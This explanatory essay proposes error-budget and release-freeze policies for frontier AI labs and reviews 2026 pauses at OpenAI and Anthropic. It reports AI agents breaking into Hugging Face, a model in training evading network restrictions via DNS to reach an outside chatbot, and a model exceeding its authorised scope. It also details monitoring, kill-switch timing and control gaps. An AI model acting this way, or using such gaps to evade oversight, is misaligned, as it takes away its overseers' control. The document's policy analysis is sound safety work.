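| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release (summer) | Its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, and early test results for Astra | Apparently not | Two weeks |
| OpenAI's work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules (August) | Tests couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability | Yes | Varied by project; release began after four weeks |
| Anthropic's higher-risk training environments (August) | Concerns about alignment and security | Apparently not | Several weeks |
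| Training and testing of OpenAI's most capable models (September) | A model in training got around network restrictions | Only for the run concerned | 11 days |
| OpenAI's release of GPT-6.1 Astra (planned for October) | The model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope | Unclear | Held back as of November 18 |
| The first stage of training for Anthropic's next model (November) | Anthropic decided to require a higher standard | No | At least six weeks |

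In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company wanted time to secure its research systems and monitor more of them. The post attributes the pauses to "we" throughout, so outsiders can't tell whether safety staff demanded them or executives proposed them.

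Only the slowdown of Astra clearly followed from a published rule. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, an upcoming model that wasn't involved in the break-in. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

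That rule had a gap, however. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but in August 2026 it was still defining the stricter security requirements while Astra was already in training. Some of Astra's training went ahead in environments that met the new requirements, while many other projects stayed paused. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on September 1 that Astra was Critical, and OpenAI began releasing the model two days later with stronger protections against harmful hacking.

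The rule did slow OpenAI down. But the company decided what would end the slowdown when it already had a valuable product waiting, which an error budget should prevent. The rule resembles a policy that stops releases when the budget runs out but doesn't set the size of the budget until then.

The September pause began with a mistake in the network settings. On September 20, a model in training used DNS, the internet's system for looking up addresses, to contact an outside chatbot. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that another model monitoring the training detected this. OpenAI then stopped training and testing all its most capable models for 11 days, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports, and resumed on October 1 with the models cut off from the internet.

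GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest case to a launch freeze, because OpenAI kept a particular product from customers over its test results. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company holds back models like this one when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, and that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage. The paper doesn't give a pass mark, so we can't tell whether the model failed a fixed test or executives just disliked the results.

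Anthropic's delay was the most voluntary. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had moved the start of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident had prompted the delay. He wanted better security against model theft and better alignment, and will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied by January.

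*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software blog Tech Trenches, objects that no outsider saw the original schedule and that only Anthropic decides when the delay ends. But it also points out that Anthropic had already told prospective investors in October that it had delayed a training run for more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so we can be fairly confident that the delay was real, but not that any rule would have forced it.

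These cases weaken the most cynical version of the sceptic's argument, that executives will always put the launch first. They also show plenty of the management support the sceptic considers essential. But none of the companies has described a rule stopping executives who wanted to go ahead, whereas Treynor Sloss could at least point to disputes the SREs had won.

### Stopping a training run within the hour

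OpenAI's nearest equivalent to an error budget policy is a rule for responding to alerts. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If the teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

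This rule puts the burden of proof on the researcher who wants to continue, as safety staff would want. The researcher has to show that nothing is wrong, and uncertainty leads to a pause. In September, the rule would have justified stopping the run that contacted the chatbot. It would not have covered the wider pause of OpenAI's other leading models, so somebody must have decided on that separately.

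OpenAI has also built a way to carry out such a decision. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes Control Room, a system that gives every research job an ID and checks it whenever the job requests output from a model. Once somebody cancels the ID, the model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, it refuses every request. The Insider adds that the monitoring model can trigger a stop itself.

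OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious. If staff then take 30 minutes to investigate and Control Room takes 35 seconds to act, a dangerous job could continue for about an hour after detection. That is a quick response for people, but an AI agent can take a great many actions in an hour.

Researchers would probably accept the rule because each pause delays work only briefly. Suppose the system raises 40 top-priority alerts in a month, 38 of them false, and staff dismiss nine in ten of the false alarms in time. They would pause about six jobs, two of them for good reason. If each pause lasted four hours, the company would lose about 24 hours of work, spread over those six jobs. Safety staff could impose delays that short without an executive's backing, but they would probably need it to delay a flagship model by a month.

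OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, so management has accepted a substantial permanent cost as well as occasional pauses.

Control Room also requires a safety case for any research job in which a model acts as an agent. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A job can't start without an approved case, which reverses the usual default. A freeze would have to withdraw the safety case as well as the job's ID. Otherwise, a researcher might be able to get a new ID and restart the same work.

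In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. It described full safety cases, as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, as an aspiration. By November, OpenAI was requiring approved "safety cases" for agents' research jobs. These documents probably still fall well short of that aspiration, although OpenAI may have made very fast progress.

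### Promises that companies loosened

Product managers can escape a release freeze by loosening the objective, and AI developers have done similar things with their safety commitments. Anthropic's first policy called for dangerous-capability tests every three months. In 2024, the company disclosed that it had finished its latest round three days late, and it extended the interval to six months because, it said, rushing made the tests worse. This reason is sensible, and the delay probably did no harm, but Anthropic still loosened its limit after exceeding it by about 3%.

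In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders or employees secretly working for a government. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders secretly working for a government. Anthropic called the change minor. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. The old standard may have been unrealistic, but a product manager who loosened a reliability objective a week before a launch would expect to be questioned about it.

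The biggest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped a promise to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, explains that the company had originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

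Anthropic's reason was that if a careful company paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace. In a related argument in November, Amodei wrote that stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable because authoritarian states must not build the technology first. If he is right, a company that kept its promise to pause could make the world less safe. This is a stronger argument against a freeze than most product managers have, but it applies whenever a competitor is close, which is when the promise would matter most.

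This goes further than loosening an objective, because Anthropic removed the freeze itself. In April, it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, as every company is. But its safety staff no longer have a written promise to point to if management doesn't want to pause. Still, Anthropic delayed its next model only nine months after dropping the promise, so the change didn't make it unwilling to stop.

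OpenAI once said it wouldn't release any model above "medium" risk. In 2025 it updated its rules, dropping that category and allowing itself to relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI argues that such a release could raise the risk to the world so much that its own safeguards would achieve less. Fortune (2025) reported that AI safety experts were divided over the changes.

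To relax its safeguards in response to a competitor, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the competitor has done, judge that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and publicly acknowledge the change. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the competitor's. These are better controls than Google places on a team that loosens an objective.

But the least careful developer could still determine how far everyone else's standards fall. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95% of attempts to misuse a model for hacking, and a competitor's block only 60%. OpenAI could lower its own rate to 61% if it concluded that hackers would use the competitor's model anyway. OpenAI would make that judgement itself, while already losing customers to the less restricted product.

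In July 2023, OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The team's leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, said the team had struggled to get computing power, and Fortune reported that it had never received anything close to the promised share. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to Leike's criticism by saying that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it.

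Here nobody needed to loosen the objective, because OpenAI had never said how much computing power the team should receive each month or who would check. If it had promised, say, 5% of its computing power every month and published the figure, the team could have shown in the second month that it was receiving less than that. The team would still have needed someone with the power to take computers away from other teams.

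### Pressure from outside the product teams

OpenAI's board committee has the strongest formal power of anyone outside management, since it can delay a release. But its directors are part-time and depend on others to tell them about problems. In November, OpenAI wrote that its safety decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee, which leaves room for decisions that neither body examines closely. An error budget could help if the monitoring system automatically notified the directors when the budget ran out, because executives then couldn't overrule the freeze without the directors knowing about it.

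Outside evaluators could make the count more trustworthy. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo Research will test whether models could covertly work against their developers. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. Depending on the project, the evaluators may see source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the engineers responsible.

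This is far more access than an auditor would get from public data, and it could settle many disputes over whether a flagged action was a real violation. But if METR found that a run had exceeded its budget, it could only tell OpenAI and eventually the public, and OpenAI would still decide whether to stop. OpenAI also chose the evaluators, so a critic may wonder whether it would choose a very harsh one again.

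OpenAI says the agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, but it seems to have given OpenAI another reason to let evaluators in.

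Illinois will require audits from 2028. An audit could catch a company that exceeded its error budget and released a model anyway, and that risk might deter some executives. But audits mostly review past decisions, so an auditor would need the power to inspect a decision while the freeze was still in force to have much effect on that release.

Lawsuits can punish careless developers but may also discourage them from counting their models' violations. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general said that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A company that kept a careful monthly record of violations would be creating evidence that could be used against it in court, so its lawyers might well prefer a vaguer record. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring every developer to report its count and treating a missing record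 as worse than one that shows many violations.

Employees can also put pressure on AI developers, which compete to hire them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi quotes Amodei's advice to recruits who joined Anthropic because of a particular safety practice. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits do so. An error budget with a public freeze rule could also attract recruits. They would need to be able to check the rule, though, or a company could get the same benefit from an impressive announcement.

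### Stopping competitors at the same time

Competition is developers' main reason for loosening their promises, so a rule that also bound their competitors would be easier to keep. Suppose a six-week delay would cost a company $500M, including $400M in business lost to rivals. Management values the added safety at $150M, and breaking the company's own written rule would cost $100M in lost staff and reputation. Keeping the rule would therefore be worth $250M, which is less than the delay would cost, so management would break it. If rivals had to stop too, the delay would cost only $100M, and management would accept it for the added safety alone.

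OpenAI made a similar proposal on November 30. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would agree on limits to their models' capabilities and demonstrate adequate safeguards before exceeding them. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards.

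It suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A model that always gave that piece a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8. Doubling the probability to 1/4 would halve the perplexity to 4, so a lower perplexity means better predictions. The companies could agree, for example, that none of them may train a model to below a certain perplexity until its monitors catch 95% of planted misbehaviour.

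A trigger based on perplexity would be numerical, so people with a launch date would find it harder to argue with than "holistic judgment". The companies would need to measure perplexity on a secret set of texts. Otherwise they could train their models on those texts or deliberately avoid them. They would also have to adjust for differences in how models split text into tokens. A bigger problem is that perplexity measures general ability to predict text. Reinforcement learning could make a model much better at hacking without improving its perplexity at all, which is presumably why OpenAI wants to use other tests as well.

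Amodei wants the law to do some of the enforcing. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he called for mandatory testing, evaluators with "employee-like access", and a rule blocking the training or release of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. Executives couldn't overrule a legal block, as they could the measures described above, but until a legislature passes one, developers can still reverse their own decisions to freeze.

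Anthropic is also experimenting with a short freeze. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research to make future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require all frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as improving capabilities and what is exempt as safety research. SREs have had a similar problem with developers who relabelled their launches as "incremental updates".

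### What an AI error budget policy would contain

An AI developer could assemble much of an error budget policy from rules that already exist somewhere. The policy in the table would cover AI agents in everyday use, where violations are common enough to count. Rarer and more serious harm would have separate rules.

| Clause | Possible wording | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Reviewers may confirm at most 10 unauthorised actions per million agent tasks in 28 days, with lower limits for more serious ones | Only as a proposal |
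| Absolute rule | No frontier model trains with live internet access, whatever the state of the budget | Yes, at OpenAI |
| Alerts | Staff pause a job unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false | Yes, at OpenAI, for training and testing |
| Means of stopping | Safety staff can cut off a model's output without the product team's help | Partly. OpenAI can do this within 35 seconds for research jobs |
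| Release freeze | When the budget runs out, no new model or agent feature goes to customers | No published rule at OpenAI or Anthropic ties a release to such a count |
| Model already in use | The company restricts the faulty feature or restores the previous model | Partly. Anthropic's safeguards engineers can reverse changes to classifiers |
| Exceptions | Only repairs that add no new capabilities may go out | Yes for web services |
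| Work during the freeze | Safety research resumes first, and product engineers help with repairs | Partly. OpenAI moved safety work to its secure systems first |
| Appeals | Only the board's safety committee can end a freeze early, and releases stay frozen while it decides | Partly. OpenAI's committee can delay a release |
| Changes to the budget | Nobody may raise it during a freeze, and the company publishes every change with its reasons | Partly. OpenAI publishes material changes to one framework within 30 days |
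| Outside check | Independent evaluators can see the raw data and publish the count | Partly, under OpenAI's new agreements |

The most important gap is the lack of a release freeze. OpenAI already measures how often its models misbehave, and it can stop a research job in seconds, but it hasn't publicly tied launches to the number of violations. The clause on appeals matters almost as much. OpenAI's directors can currently intervene to stop a release, but under this policy a freeze would stay in place unless they intervened to lift it.

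The ban on raising the budget during a freeze should also cover changing the definition of a violation. Otherwise, a company that couldn't raise the budget could reclassify some of the unauthorised actions as authorised. If the budget was too strict, the company could raise it once the freeze was over.

A company would probably do best to try freezes first on agent features, such as permission to send email or spend a customer's money. Freezing one of these for a few weeks would cost the company far less than holding back a flagship model, so executives would have less reason to overrule the safety team. The team would also learn which clauses of the freeze policy people tried to get around before relying on them for something more dangerous.
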